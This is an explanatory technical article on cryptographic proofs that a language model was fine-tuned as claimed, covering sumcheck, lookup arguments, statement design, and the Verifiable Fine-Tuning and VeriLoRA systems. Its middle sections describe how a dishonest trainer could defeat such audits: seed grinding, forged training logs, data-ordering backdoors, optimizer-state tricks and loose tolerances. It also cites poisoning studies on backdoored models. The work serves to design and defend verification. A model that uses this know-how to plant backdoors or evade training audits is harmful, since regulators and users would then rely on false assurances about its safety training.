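# Proving That a Model Was Fine-Tuned as Claimed

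## What it means to prove a fine-tuning stage

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained machine-learning model. Developers often describe how they fine-tuned a model, but outsiders mostly have to trust the description because the training data and the resulting weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are trade secrets. A stage proof is a cryptographic proof that a stated fine-tuning procedure turned one fixed set of weights into another. Whoever checks the proof doesn't need to see the data or the new weights.

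Suppose a company downloads a published language model with 7 billion weights, trains it further on a private collection of dangerous requests paired with refusals, and tells a regulator that its product has been through this safety training. The regulator could demand the files, but the company would rather not hand them over. It could also question the finished model, but the answers would not reveal which training produced them. With a stage proof, the company sends a few short values and a proof, and the regulator runs a checking program that accepts or rejects the proof. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), an early proof system for neural-network training, describes the same arrangement, with an AI company as prover, a government agency as verifier, and a training procedure that both agree on beforehand.

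### Training stages and the training step

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them using an enormous body of text until these predictions are good. The resulting model continues text fluently but is not yet a good assistant, and it may answer a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. Later training stages try to correct both problems.

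Supervised fine-tuning trains on fixed example conversations. It uses the same loss as pretraining, a loss being a number that measures how badly the model predicted. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write it for a text x₁, x₂, … as

L = − Σᵢ mᵢ₊₁ · log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁ … xᵢ)

where the mask m is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. Pretraining counts practically every token. Supervised fine-tuning puts zeros on the user's prompt, so that the model learns to write the answers and not the questions. Preference training works with pairs of answers to one prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers, called rollouts, and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns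 a number.

Safety fine-tuning can use any of these methods. Underneath, they all repeat the same small operation thousands of times, the training step, which has three parts:

- The forward pass runs a batch of texts through the layers of the network. Each layer multiplies its input by weight matrices and applies a few non-linear functions. At the end stands the loss.
- The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient G: for each weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes.
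- The update moves each weight a little against its gradient, W ← W − ηG, where η is the learning rate. Common optimizers such as AdamW also keep two running averages per weight and use them to size the move.

Liang and colleagues point out that preference methods change only the loss in this scheme. But reinforcement learning complicates the proof because the texts in each batch depend on the weights that generated them.

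Updating all 7 billion weights takes a lot of memory, and many developers avoid it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It leaves each original weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, with 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, B is 4096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4096, so together they have 65,536 trained entries, about 0.4% as many as W. B starts at zero, so training starts exactly from the base model. In practice, a constant scaling factor multiplies BA. The method is based on the hypothesis that the weight changes needed for a new task have low rank. In experiments by Hu and colleagues on GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288. After training, the developer can add BA to W and store a single matrix, so the model needs no extra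 computation when it runs.

According to *AILoRA* (2025), LoRA remains one of the most widely adopted ways to fine-tune efficiently. It is the natural place to start with proofs because it changes so little of the model, and *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first proof system for it. However, the frozen matrices still take part in every forward and backward pass.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

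Before the company can prove anything about hidden weights, it has to commit to a specific set of weights. A commitment is a short value computed from a large piece of data, like a fingerprint. One way to build one is with a Merkle tree. The company cuts the data into pieces and hashes each piece, producing a short digest that changes unpredictably with any change in the input. It then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this until a single digest remains, which changes if any weight changes.

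A good commitment is binding, meaning that the company cannot later find different weights that match it. It should also be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data. Plain hashing is not fully hiding, because a regulator who suspected that the company had trained on a certain dataset could hash that dataset and compare the results. Mixing in secret random numbers prevents this comparison. In these proof systems, the company can also "open" a commitment at a chosen position, revealing the value there and showing that it matches the committed data without revealing the rest.

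A zero-knowledge proof then establishes a claim about the committed data. Three properties define it.

Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim can get it accepted. Soundness means that a false claim gets through only with negligible probability, whatever the prover tries. Most practical systems guarantee soundness only against provers with realistic computing power, so cryptographers strictly call them "arguments" rather than proofs. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Formally, there must be an efficient program, called a simulator, that produces transcripts of the proof without access to the secrets, and nobody can efficiently distinguish these transcripts from real ones. The real transcripts therefore cannot leak anything useful.

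*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) stresses that checking a proof usually takes far less computation than producing one. Without that difference, a regulator would need its own data centre to check proofs.

### Sumcheck for matrix products

Most of the arithmetic in a training step is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The regulator doesn't want to repeat them or, in this setting, see the matrices. The sumcheck protocol addresses both problems. It works with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, a number system called a finite field.

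Suppose the company claims that Z = XY. Each matrix has a unique polynomial that reproduces its entries when the variables spell out a row and column number in binary, and that has degree at most one in each variable. Write these polynomials as X̃, Ỹ and Z̃. They also take values at points that correspond to no entry at all, and this is what makes the method work. If Z is wrong in even one entry, Z̃ differs from the correct polynomial at almost every point. So the regulator picks a random point (u, v), and it is enough to check one equation there:

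Z̃(u, v) = Σₖ X̃(u, k) · Ỹ(k, v)

The sum still has 4096 terms. Sumcheck removes it in 12 rounds, each of which halves the number of terms.

A sum with two terms is enough to illustrate a whole round. Suppose the vectors are (1, 2) and (3, 5), and the prover claims that 1·3 + 2·5 = 13. The polynomials 1 + t and 3 + 2t give the vectors' entries at t = 0 and t = 1. The prover sends their product, q(t) = 3 + 5t + 2t². The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 3 + 10 = 13, then picks a random t, say 7. Since q(7) = 136 and the original polynomials also give 8 · 17 = 136, the verifier accepts the claim. A prover who claimed 14 would have to send a different quadratic, perhaps 3 + 6t + 2t², which passes the addition check but gives 143 at t = 7. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and with a prime near 2²⁵⁴, the size VeriLoRA uses, there is almost no chance that the random t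 is one of them.

After the last round, the regulator needs one value of X̃ and one of Ỹ, and the company opens the commitments at those points. For the 4096 by 4096 product, the chance that a false claim passes is below 2⁻²⁴⁸. The basic protocol leaks some values, so zero-knowledge versions mask them. The company can also replace the exchange of messages with a file that anyone can check later, by deriving each "random" challenge from a hash of all the earlier messages. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) argues that all fast provers of this general kind owe their speed to sumcheck.

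### Lookup arguments for everything else

Sumcheck suits additions and multiplications. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, also needs functions that have no short exact formula in those operations, such as softmax and activation functions. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Activation functions are applied to each layer's output so that the network can represent more than a straight-line relationship.

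The way round is a public table of every allowed input with its correct output. A lookup argument proves that each hidden input–output pair in the computation is a row of that table, without revealing which row. First a random number from the verifier compresses each pair into a single number. Call the compressed pairs from the computation s₁, s₂, … and the compressed table rows t₁, t₂, …, and let mⱼ count how often the computation uses row j. Then the prover shows that

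Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

at a random β. A pair that is missing from the table puts a term on the left that nothing on the right can cancel, so the two sides agree only for a few unlucky values of β. Both sides are sums, and sumcheck takes over from there.

Lookup tables are limited in size, and VeriLoRA's, with 65,536 rows, are too small to cover the range of softmax inputs. But because eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ · eᵇ, the prover can split a large exponent into digits, look each one up in a small table and multiply the results.

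### Why the weights first become whole numbers

Graphics processors train models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after nearly every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. Arithmetic modulo a prime is exact, so this kind of reordering doesn't affect the result.

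The usual answer is to convert weights and activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers) to whole numbers before proving. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, write the conversion as x̄ = round(S·x) for a fixed scale S. With S = 4096, the weight 0.3172 becomes 1299 and the activation −1.25 becomes −5120. Their product, −6,650,880, includes the factor S twice, so the procedure divides by 4096 and rounds to −1624, which represents −0.39648, compared with a true product of −0.3965. Extra checks in the proof ensure that the rounding is correct and that no number grows large enough to wrap around the prime.

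The drawback is that the proof covers a whole-number version of the training, not the floating-point run on the company's processors. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), who prove the scores of reward models in *VRMaaS*, state explicitly that their proof covers this configured whole-number execution. The difference may hardly matter for a single score, but small differences can build up over thousands of updates, and a company that sells the weights from its floating-point run is selling weights that the proof does not cover. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, consider the gap unacceptable for training and propose encoding the floating-point rounding rules in the proof itself. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, instead use a sumcheck that tolerates small errors. Existing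 provers for language models mostly use whole numbers.

### The basic stage statement

With these pieces the company's claim fits on one line:

θ₁ = 𝒜(θ₀, D, r)

Here θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, D for the fine-tuning data, r for the randomness (the seed that shuffles the data and sets the adapter's starting values), 𝒜 for the whole procedure and θ₁ for the final weights. The script 𝒜 is unrelated to the adapter matrix A. The company proves that it knows values of θ₀, D, r and θ₁ that match the published commitments and satisfy the equation. In the example, the parts divide as follows.

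| Part | What the regulator sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights θ₀ | Everything, since the model is public | Nothing |
| Procedure 𝒜: loss, optimizer, learning rates, adapter rank, number of steps, rounding rules | The full description | Nothing |
| Data D | A commitment | The texts |
| Randomness r | A commitment, or the seed itself if the parties agree on one | The seed, if only committed |
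| Final weights θ₁ | A commitment | The weights |
| Activations, gradients, optimizer averages | At most commitments | All values |

If the base model were proprietary, θ₀ would be hidden and the regulator would get only a commitment to it. 𝒜 contains a chain of training steps. The proof has to show that each step is correct and starts from the weights and optimizer averages that the previous step ended with.

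The equation puts no condition on where θ₀ came from. It can hold for carefully pretrained weights, random numbers, or a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Because the base model is public, the regulator can confirm which model the company started from, but not how the publisher trained it. A whole-run proof would show this by covering all training from the initial random weights onward. An outcome proof, such as the one Liang and colleagues propose, does not depend on the training history. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks test texts, and the proof establishes the model's score on them.

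A proof of a fine-tuning stage is sound whatever the starting weights θ₀ are, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' claim that "if pre-training is not verifiable, nothing downstream is" is too strong if taken literally. It may well be right as a warning about how far to trust a finished model whose pre-training is unverified.

The value of a stage proof depends partly on how much less computation it takes than a proof of the whole training run. Fine-tuning may be a small fraction of all the training, but every proved step still passes through the full base model. The value also depends on what an auditor can conclude about a model's behaviour from an accepted proof of safety fine-tuning when nobody has proved anything about the starting weights.

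## Writing the statement so that a valid proof means something

A sound proof establishes only that θ₁ = 𝒜(θ₀, D, r). The trainer can freely choose anything the statement leaves open, and a dishonest trainer can do so after seeing which option gives the model it wants. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found this problem in an auditing system that re-runs selected parts of a fine-tuning job instead of checking a cryptographic proof. They removed fields from the training record to see what cheating would go undetected. Without the fingerprint of the specification, the trainer could swap the base model unnoticed. Without the batch field, it could train on data it had never committed to, and without the checkpoint field, it could forge a checkpoint.

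### A checklist for the statement

| Field | What the statement should fix | What a dishonest trainer gains if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A hash of the exact weights, plus the adapter's starting values | It can start from a model that it has already tampered with |
| Dataset | A commitment dated before training, with proved conditions on the data | It can choose or invent the data afterwards |
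| Preprocessing | The exact code for templates, tokenizing and truncation | It can cut the refusals out of the examples |
| Batches | Batch size, and every example once per pass, in an order computed from the seed | It can steer the model with approved examples |
| Seed | A value that the trainer could neither choose nor predict | It can repeat the run until luck produces a flaw |
| Loss | The formula, the token mask and any extra terms | It can train towards another goal, or towards none |
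| Optimizer | All constants, the learning-rate schedule and the starting averages | It can write a weight change of its choice into the averages |
| Steps | The exact number, and which checkpoint is final | It can stop early, or pick among thousands of checkpoints |
| Final weights | A hash that the verifier can recompute from the delivered model | It can prove one model and deliver another |

A model's name is not enough to identify the base model, because publishers revise their files. Xia and colleagues specify the name, the revision and a commitment to the weights. Fixing the adapter's starting values in the statement is just as important. Otherwise, the trainer can train a backdoored adapter in private, start the official run from it and prove a few harmless steps.

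The dataset commitment prevents later changes to the data, but on its own it shows a regulator only that some dataset exists. The regulator learns more if the proof also shows that the committed data meets a condition, such as "at least 10,000 of these examples come from a published refusal set", or if a trusted inspector reads the data. Even a full inspection has limits, because *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that individual examples don't reliably show what a model will learn from them together.

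Preprocessing can keep the committed data from reaching the model. Suppose the trainer's template puts 2,048 tokens of filler before each example, and the code then keeps only the first 2,048 tokens. The committed examples still contain their refusals, but the model trains only on the filler.

The optimizer is the least obvious case. AdamW updates its two running averages, m and v, with the gradient g:

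m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − ηλθ

Here m̂ and v̂ are m and v after a standard correction for the first few steps, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and λ sets a slow decay of the weights towards zero. Both averages, m and v, should start at zero. If the trainer can choose the starting value of m, it can solve these equations for a value that moves the weights to any point it likes in a single step, whatever the data. The proof would still be valid, even though the trainer could have prepared the adapter elsewhere. A stage that continues an earlier one should instead take its averages from that stage's committed end state.

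Xia and colleagues make the same point about checkpoints. The adapter weights alone do not determine the next step, so their checkpoints also contain both averages, the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the data.

### Valid proofs of nothing

Some statements fix every field and are still worthless. All of the following allow a perfectly sound proof of "safety fine-tuning":

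- **Zero learning rate.** Both terms of the AdamW update contain η, so with η = 0 the trainer can run 3,000 steps on excellent refusal data and end with the base model.
- **Zero adapter scale.** If the constant that multiplies BA is zero, the model computes exactly what it computed before.
- **Two zero matrices.** The gradient for B contains A as a factor, and the gradient for A contains B. Training normally starts with only B at zero. If A starts at zero too, neither ever moves.
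- **An empty mask.** If the loss mask is 0 for every token, the loss and all its gradients are zero.
- **One step.** After the usual correction, AdamW's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. At η = 0.0002 that is a very small change, and a schedule that warms up from zero can make it smaller still.
- **Some dataset exists.** If the statement only claims that the trainer knows data leading from θ₀ to θ₁, a thousand copies of a blank page may qualify.

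A verifier who reads the full procedure will notice most of these bad configurations, but one who sees only a hash of it will not, because the hash doesn't reveal the settings. The verifier therefore needs the procedure in readable form, with minimum values for the learning rate, the adapter scale and the number of steps. These minimums still don't guarantee that the model learned anything, so showing that it did requires an outcome proof.

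### Forged training histories

An older kind of evidence, which takes less computation, shows what happens when the trainer is free to choose the data. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a scheme in which the trainer logs checkpoints, batches and settings during training, and the verifier recomputes some of the steps. Because different hardware rounds differently, the verifier accepts a recomputed checkpoint that is close enough to the logged one.

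*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that one sequence of checkpoints can fit different datasets. In unlearning, a company promises that its model no longer depends on a certain person's data. The company could instead edit its training log without changing the model. For each step whose batch contained that person's record, it would try many replacement batches without the record and log the one whose update comes closest to the original checkpoint.

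This works because an update averages over the examples in a batch. If σ² is the total variance of the update from a single example and b is the batch size, the average lies further than ε from its mean with probability at most σ²/(bε²). For large b, almost all batches therefore give nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues tested this on LeNet5, a very small classifier of handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the replacement batch produced weights within about 10⁻⁶ of the logged ones. When they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error still stayed below 10⁻⁴. They tested only single training steps and present these as initial results.

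A trainer who may choose its batches freely can still do this when the proof is exact and needs no tolerance. It can run the procedure on the replacement batches, keep the resulting weights and prove that run honestly. If the small errors don't build up, the result closely resembles a model trained on the forbidden data. Fixing the data and the batches before training starts protects against this.

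Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning only makes sense as a claim about the algorithm the owner ran, and they suggest checking that claim with verifiable computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists later attacks that produce false logs with little compute. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) argue that a provably robust check of such logs requires a better understanding of optimization in deep learning.

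### Steering a model by data order

The order of the data affects the result even when the data are fixed. Take a single weight w that starts at 0, with η = 0.1. Batch A pulls it towards 1 through the gradient w − 1, and batch B pulls it towards −1 through the gradient w + 1. A first gives 0.1, then −0.01. B first gives −0.1, then +0.01. In general, for N batches with losses L₁, …, L_N, plain gradient descent ends at

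θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁) + …

where θ₁ here means the weights before the first batch. The η term is the same in any order. The η² term depends on which batch came first. Reordering alone therefore has a limited effect per pass, but a trainer who can also repeat or omit examples controls the η term too.

Experiments in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) are consistent with this. Changing only the order of whole batches lowered an image classifier's test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, but barely affected a classifier of news articles. Regrouping the images into different batches brought image classifiers close to random guessing.

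They also planted a backdoor using only clean, correctly labelled images. They computed the update that a batch of tampered images would cause, sampled 300 clean batches, and trained on the one whose update was most similar. With a trigger covering the whole image, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to 91% of triggered test images when the attacker could see the model, and to 68% when the attacker could not. Training on tampered images raised the rate to over 99%. With a different trigger, made of nine white lines, the rate was 34% at best. The attack depends on leaving out some examples and repeating others, so a proof that every example belongs to the committed dataset doesn't prevent it.

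Later results are mixed. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports 99.5% test accuracy with two fixed orders and 0.30% with random order, using the same data and compute. It warns that no existing data audit can detect such an influence. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) found that placing selected examples first reduced accuracy only modestly.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on data containing poisoned examples. The backdoor was strongest when the poisoned examples were shuffled evenly through the run, and enough clean training afterwards removed it almost completely. None of these experiments planted a backdoor in a large language model by ordering clean data, but they do give an auditor reason to require a fixed order. A random order still offers no protection if the data themselves are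 bad.

A proof can enforce the stricter rule with modest overhead. In the lookup equation from the previous section, mⱼ is the number of times the computation uses row j of the table. If the table lists the dataset's positions and every mⱼ is 1, the equation shows that one pass used every example exactly once. The proof must also show that the order follows from the seed.

### Repeated runs and public randomness

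That leaves the seed itself. Suppose 1% of honest runs happen to show a flaw that the trainer wants, for instance a model that passes the usual refusal tests but still answers one type of dangerous request. The trainer runs the whole stage 500 times in private with different seeds. The probability that at least one run has the flaw is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

and 69 runs already give an even chance. The trainer then proves only the run it likes. That proof is valid, because the run happened exactly as stated. The other 499 runs need no proofs, so they cost no more than ordinary training.

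The remedy is to draw the seed after everything else is fixed:

1. The trainer publishes dated commitments to the base model, the data and the procedure.
2. A public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at regular times, releases its next value.
3. Anyone can hash that value together with the commitments to get the seed.
4. The proof shows that the shuffling and the adapter's starting values come from this seed.

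Xia and colleagues similarly use a beacon to choose which training steps the auditor will re-run. After the trainer seals its records, their protocol hashes the sealed record chain with the first value that the drand beacon releases afterward. Several servers operate drand jointly, so nobody can predict its output unless enough of them collude. They also require that the trainer be unable to choose among several seals or beacon values after seeing the randomness.

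The same condition is the weak point when the beacon supplies a training seed. Changing one comma in the data gives a new commitment and therefore a new seed. A trainer can register 500 nearly identical datasets, train on all of them and prove only the run it prefers. Commitments that hide the data make this worse, because outsiders can't tell that the datasets are nearly identical. The trainer can also register one dataset, dislike the result and start again with a "corrected" version.

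A public register helps if the trainer has to account for every entry, including abandoned runs. With k registered runs, the chance that at least one of them has the 1% flaw is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, or about 3% for three runs and 10% for ten, so the auditor can at least calculate how much repeated runs improved the trainer's chances of getting it. A trainer could defeat this count by registering runs under other company names. The trainer must also fix the number of steps in advance, since otherwise it could choose among the checkpoints within each run.

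Public randomness removes the benefit of choosing a lucky seed, but it doesn't protect against a dataset that produces the flaw under almost any seed.

A trainer who also wants to hide which examples each batch contains can commit to a secret number before the beacon releases its value, then hash the two together to get the seed. Neither side controls the seed, and the order of the examples stays private.

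### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, by Akgül and colleagues, is the most complete attempt to put such a statement into a proof system. It covers adapter training from a public base model. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash of the base weights, a commitment to the dataset and a hash of a manifest. The manifest lists the data sources and licences, the preprocessing code, the batch sampling method, the adapter's positions and ranks, the optimizer settings and the permitted numerical errors. The proof takes its constants from the manifest, so a trainer who declares one learning rate and uses another should be unable to produce a valid proof. Proofs failed when the team deliberately introduced learning-rate spikes and altered β₂.

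Each leaf of the dataset's Merkle tree is a hash of one example with its label, source, licence and preprocessing digest. The trainer also proves quotas by category:

Σₜ M eₜ ≤ γ

The vector eₜ marks the examples used at step t, the matrix M sorts them into categories, and γ sets the maximum number from each category in one epoch (a pass through the training data). In the experiments, these limits included 1,800 safety examples and 600 medical ones. A run with no refusal examples would still satisfy them, so an auditor of safety fine-tuning would need to add a minimum.

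Batches come from either a public or a private sampler. With the public sampler, the verifier recomputes every batch's positions from a shared seed, and the trainer supplies Merkle paths showing that the examples are in the dataset. With the private sampler, the positions stay hidden, and the trainer proves in zero knowledge that the examples are in the dataset, which adds about 6% to proving time.

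The trainer picks a private seed for each run and never reveals it, so they could secretly try 500 seeds. A notary can record the commitments before training, but no rule requires the seed to be chosen after they are recorded. The paper's threat model lists six kinds of cheating, from out-of-policy examples to tampered manifests, but not repeated runs.

For each step, the proof covers the forward and backward pass, the AdamW equations, and the link from the old averages to the new ones. It uses a lookup table for the reciprocal square root. Because softmax is also approximate, Akgül and colleagues turn the update equation into a range check that lets each coordinate differ from the exact result by at most the softmax error budget plus the rounding error. The default softmax budget is 0.003.

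Read literally, that tolerance is far too loose. An AdamW step typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate, which Xia and colleagues set to 0.0002 in their main LoRA runs. A trainer could ignore the gradient, move each weight in any direction it chose, and stay within the tolerance at every step. Akgül and colleagues answer that the system enforces the bounds at each step and chains the steps by hashes, but neither stops permitted errors from adding up. A usable version would need either a much smaller tolerance on the weights or exact rules that allow only one correct result for the approximate functions.

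Recursive aggregation then combines the step proofs. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can prove that two step proofs both pass and that the first ends at the hash where the second begins. Repeating this in a tree merges 10,000 proofs into one in 14 rounds, which took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs.

The statement also needs to specify what the final hash covers. The paper defines it in one place as a hash of the weights and in another as a hash of the previous hash, the latest update, the learning rate and other step data. Only the first definition lets a customer hash the delivered file and compare the result with the final hash.

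Akgül and colleagues report that proving each step takes 16.8 seconds at adapter rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, both at 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, proving a step at rank 8 takes 40 seconds. Checking the final proof, which is about 4 MB, takes 181 milliseconds on an ARM laptop. The fine-tuned model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, is 2% to 3% higher than with ordinary adapter training.

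The paper names neither the base model nor its number of parameters. It describes the proving hardware as a server with up to four 80 GB GPUs of unspecified type, and the proof software only as "a modern SNARK/STARK stack", meaning one of the two main families of short proofs. It mentions published build files, manifests and scripts but doesn't link to them. The run lengths are also inconsistent. One pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, but the aggregation figures assume 10,000 steps per epoch. At 16.8 seconds per step, proving would take about 15 hours for the shorter run and about 47 for the longer one, if the server proves one step at a time.

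Without a model size, we can't use the 16.8 seconds to estimate the proving time for the 7-billion-weight model in the earlier example. The paper is more useful as a design for the statement than as evidence of how long proving takes.

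## Proving low-rank adapter training, and why the frozen base still costs

VeriLoRA is a better guide to proving time. Liao and colleagues specify less of the statement to be proved than Akgül and colleagues do, but they describe the proof of a training step in detail and name the models and hardware they measured. Sun, Li and Zhang had already shown in *zkLLM* how to prove that a finished language model produced a given output. VeriLoRA reuses their lookup argument and their method of chaining subproofs, and adds the backward pass and the weight update.

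### One proved step

A transformer is a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-2-7B. Each layer takes a matrix X with one row per token and works in two halves. Attention lets tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward block F then processes each token separately:

Q = X′W_Q, K = X′W_K, V = X′W_V

O = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V · W_P

R = X + O

Y = R + F(R′)

Here d is the width of the layer, and X′ and R′ are copies of X and R with every row normalized to a standard scale. W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_P are weight matrices, and F contains three more weight matrices and an activation function. The last two lines contain the residual connections, where each half of the layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

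VeriLoRA replaces the value projection W_V with W_V + BA in every layer and freezes everything else. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The prover commits to the frozen weights and to the current A and B.
2. It runs an example through all the layers and proves each layer's computation, using sumcheck for the matrix products and lookups for softmax and the activation function.
3. It goes back from the last layer to the first, computes the gradients for every A and B, and proves these computations too.
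4. It proves the updates A ← A − η·∂L/∂A and B ← B − η·∂L/∂B.

The subproofs run in the opposite order to the computation. The prover starts with a claim about the final result, and each subproof replaces a claim about an output with claims about the inputs that produced it. This continues until the only claims left are about committed values, which the prover opens.

A small matrix product shows how this works. Suppose X′ has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), W_V has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the prover claims that their product Z has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random point, say u = 2 for the rows and v = 3 for the columns. Evaluating the matrices' polynomials there amounts to mixing the two rows with weights 1 − u = −1 and u = 2, and the two columns with weights 1 − v = −2 and v = 3. The rows of X′ become (5, 6), the columns of W_V become (8, 10), and all of Z becomes the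 single number 100. The claim about four entries has shrunk to one sum:

5·8 + 6·10 = 100

One sumcheck round, with random value t = 4, reduces this sum to a single product, 9 · 16 = 144, where 9 is a value of the polynomial for X′ and 16 is a value of the polynomial for W_V. Because W_V is frozen, the prover justifies the 16 by opening the base commitment. The 9 depends on activations from the layers below, so the next subproof has to justify it.

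The adapter adds two thin products, since X′(W_V + BA) = X′W_V + (X′B)A. The prover handles them the same way, except that it opens the commitments to the current A and B.

The prover uses lookup tables to show that activation functions were computed correctly. In the feed-forward block of a Llama model, the function is φ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Suppose a table lists inputs and outputs in hundredths, and the preceding matrix product gives a hidden value of 1.50273, stored as 150,273 in units a thousand times finer. The prover splits this integer into 1000·150 + 273. It then shows that the table contains the row (150, 123), which encodes φ(1.5) ≈ 1.23, and that the remainder 273 lies in the allowed range from −500 to 499. The backward pass needs the slope of φ at the same point, so the prover looks up the row (150, 104) in a second table. Softmax takes more work because VeriLoRA splits each of its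 inputs into five digits and looks up each one.

### What VeriLoRA leaves out

At rank 8, adapters on all 32 value projections of Llama-2-7B would contain about 2.1 million trained parameters, or 0.03% of the model. Developers often adapt several matrices per layer, and VeriLoRA's protocol would need extra gradient equations to cover the additional matrices.

The update rule is plain gradient descent, without the running averages used in AdamW, which Akgül and colleagues cover. Plain gradient descent is much easier to prove because it needs no square roots or divisions, but fixed-point rounding can erase its small updates. The *zkLLM* code by Sun and colleagues multiplies weights by 65,536 and rounds them, so the smallest possible change to a weight is about 0.000015. With a learning rate of 0.0002 and a gradient of 0.01, the update is 0.000002, which rounds to zero. A trainer could prove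 thousands of such steps correctly without changing any weight. Adapter weights therefore need a finer scale than the base, and the statement being proved should specify that scale. Liao and colleagues give neither a learning rate nor a scale for A and B.

The statement that VeriLoRA proves has two gaps. VeriLoRA starts both A and B at random values, not just A, so training begins from a slightly altered model. It also draws each batch "from the training dataset" without proving that the batch belongs to a committed dataset. A trainer would have to add the commitments and batch rules from the previous section.

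All the measurements cover a single step on one example from C4, a public collection of web text. Liao and colleagues report time and memory but not loss or accuracy after training, so the experiments don't show that many of these fixed-point steps in a row produce a useful model.

### Why the frozen weights stay in the proof

Even if only 0.03% of the weights change, the proof can't skip most of the frozen ones, because they determine how the adapter should change.

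Take a network with three single-number layers that computes w₃ · w₂ · (w₁ + ba) · x. Only b and a are trainable. If e is the slope of the loss with respect to the output, the gradient for b is

e · w₃ · w₂ · a · x

Both frozen weights above the adapter are factors in the gradient, and w₁ affects it through e because the loss depends on the output. A trainer who could use a false w₃ in the proof could make the gradient as large as they liked, or reverse its sign and so train the adapter towards the opposite goal.

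For full-size layers, an operation count shows how much work remains. Take a layer that computes Z = XW, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Z. Ordinary training needs three matrix products:

- Z = XW, the forward pass.
- GWᵀ, the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer below needs.
- XᵀG, the gradient for the weights, which only the update of W needs.

Each of the three products does one multiplication and one addition per weight position for each token. A model with N weights therefore needs about 2N operations per token for each product, or 6N in total. Freezing W removes only the third product and leaves 4N, plus a small amount for the adapters, so freezing over 99.9% of the weights saves only about a third of the arithmetic. For a model with 7 billion weights, the total falls from 42 billion operations per token to about 28 billion.

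Even this saving depends on the order of multiplication. As written, VeriLoRA first computes the full gradient XᵀG for the combined matrix W_V + BA and then multiplies it by Aᵀ to get the gradient for B. But

(XᵀG)Aᵀ = Xᵀ(GAᵀ)

and the right-hand side never forms the large matrix. With 1,024 tokens, a width of 4,096 and rank 8, the left-hand order takes about 17.3 billion multiplications and the right-hand order about 67 million. The gradient for A allows the same rearrangement. In exact arithmetic the two orders agree, but intermediate rounding can make them differ slightly, so the procedure has to say which one it uses.

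### Proving time follows the size of the matrices

The ratio of 4N to 6N describes the arithmetic of training. Proving time doesn't follow it closely, because sumcheck avoids repeating the multiplications.

Multiplying a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix of activations by a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes 17.2 billion multiplications, which the GPU has to do once. To prove the result, the prover mixes the rows of one matrix and the columns of the other, as in the small example, and then runs sumcheck on two vectors of 4,096 numbers. The prover's work grows roughly with the total number of entries in the two matrices and their product, which is about 25 million. About 17 million of those entries belong to the frozen weights.

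This makes a batch of one example inefficient. With eight examples in the batch, the activation matrices grow eightfold but the weight matrix stays the same size, so the number of entries per example falls from about 25 million to 10.5 million.

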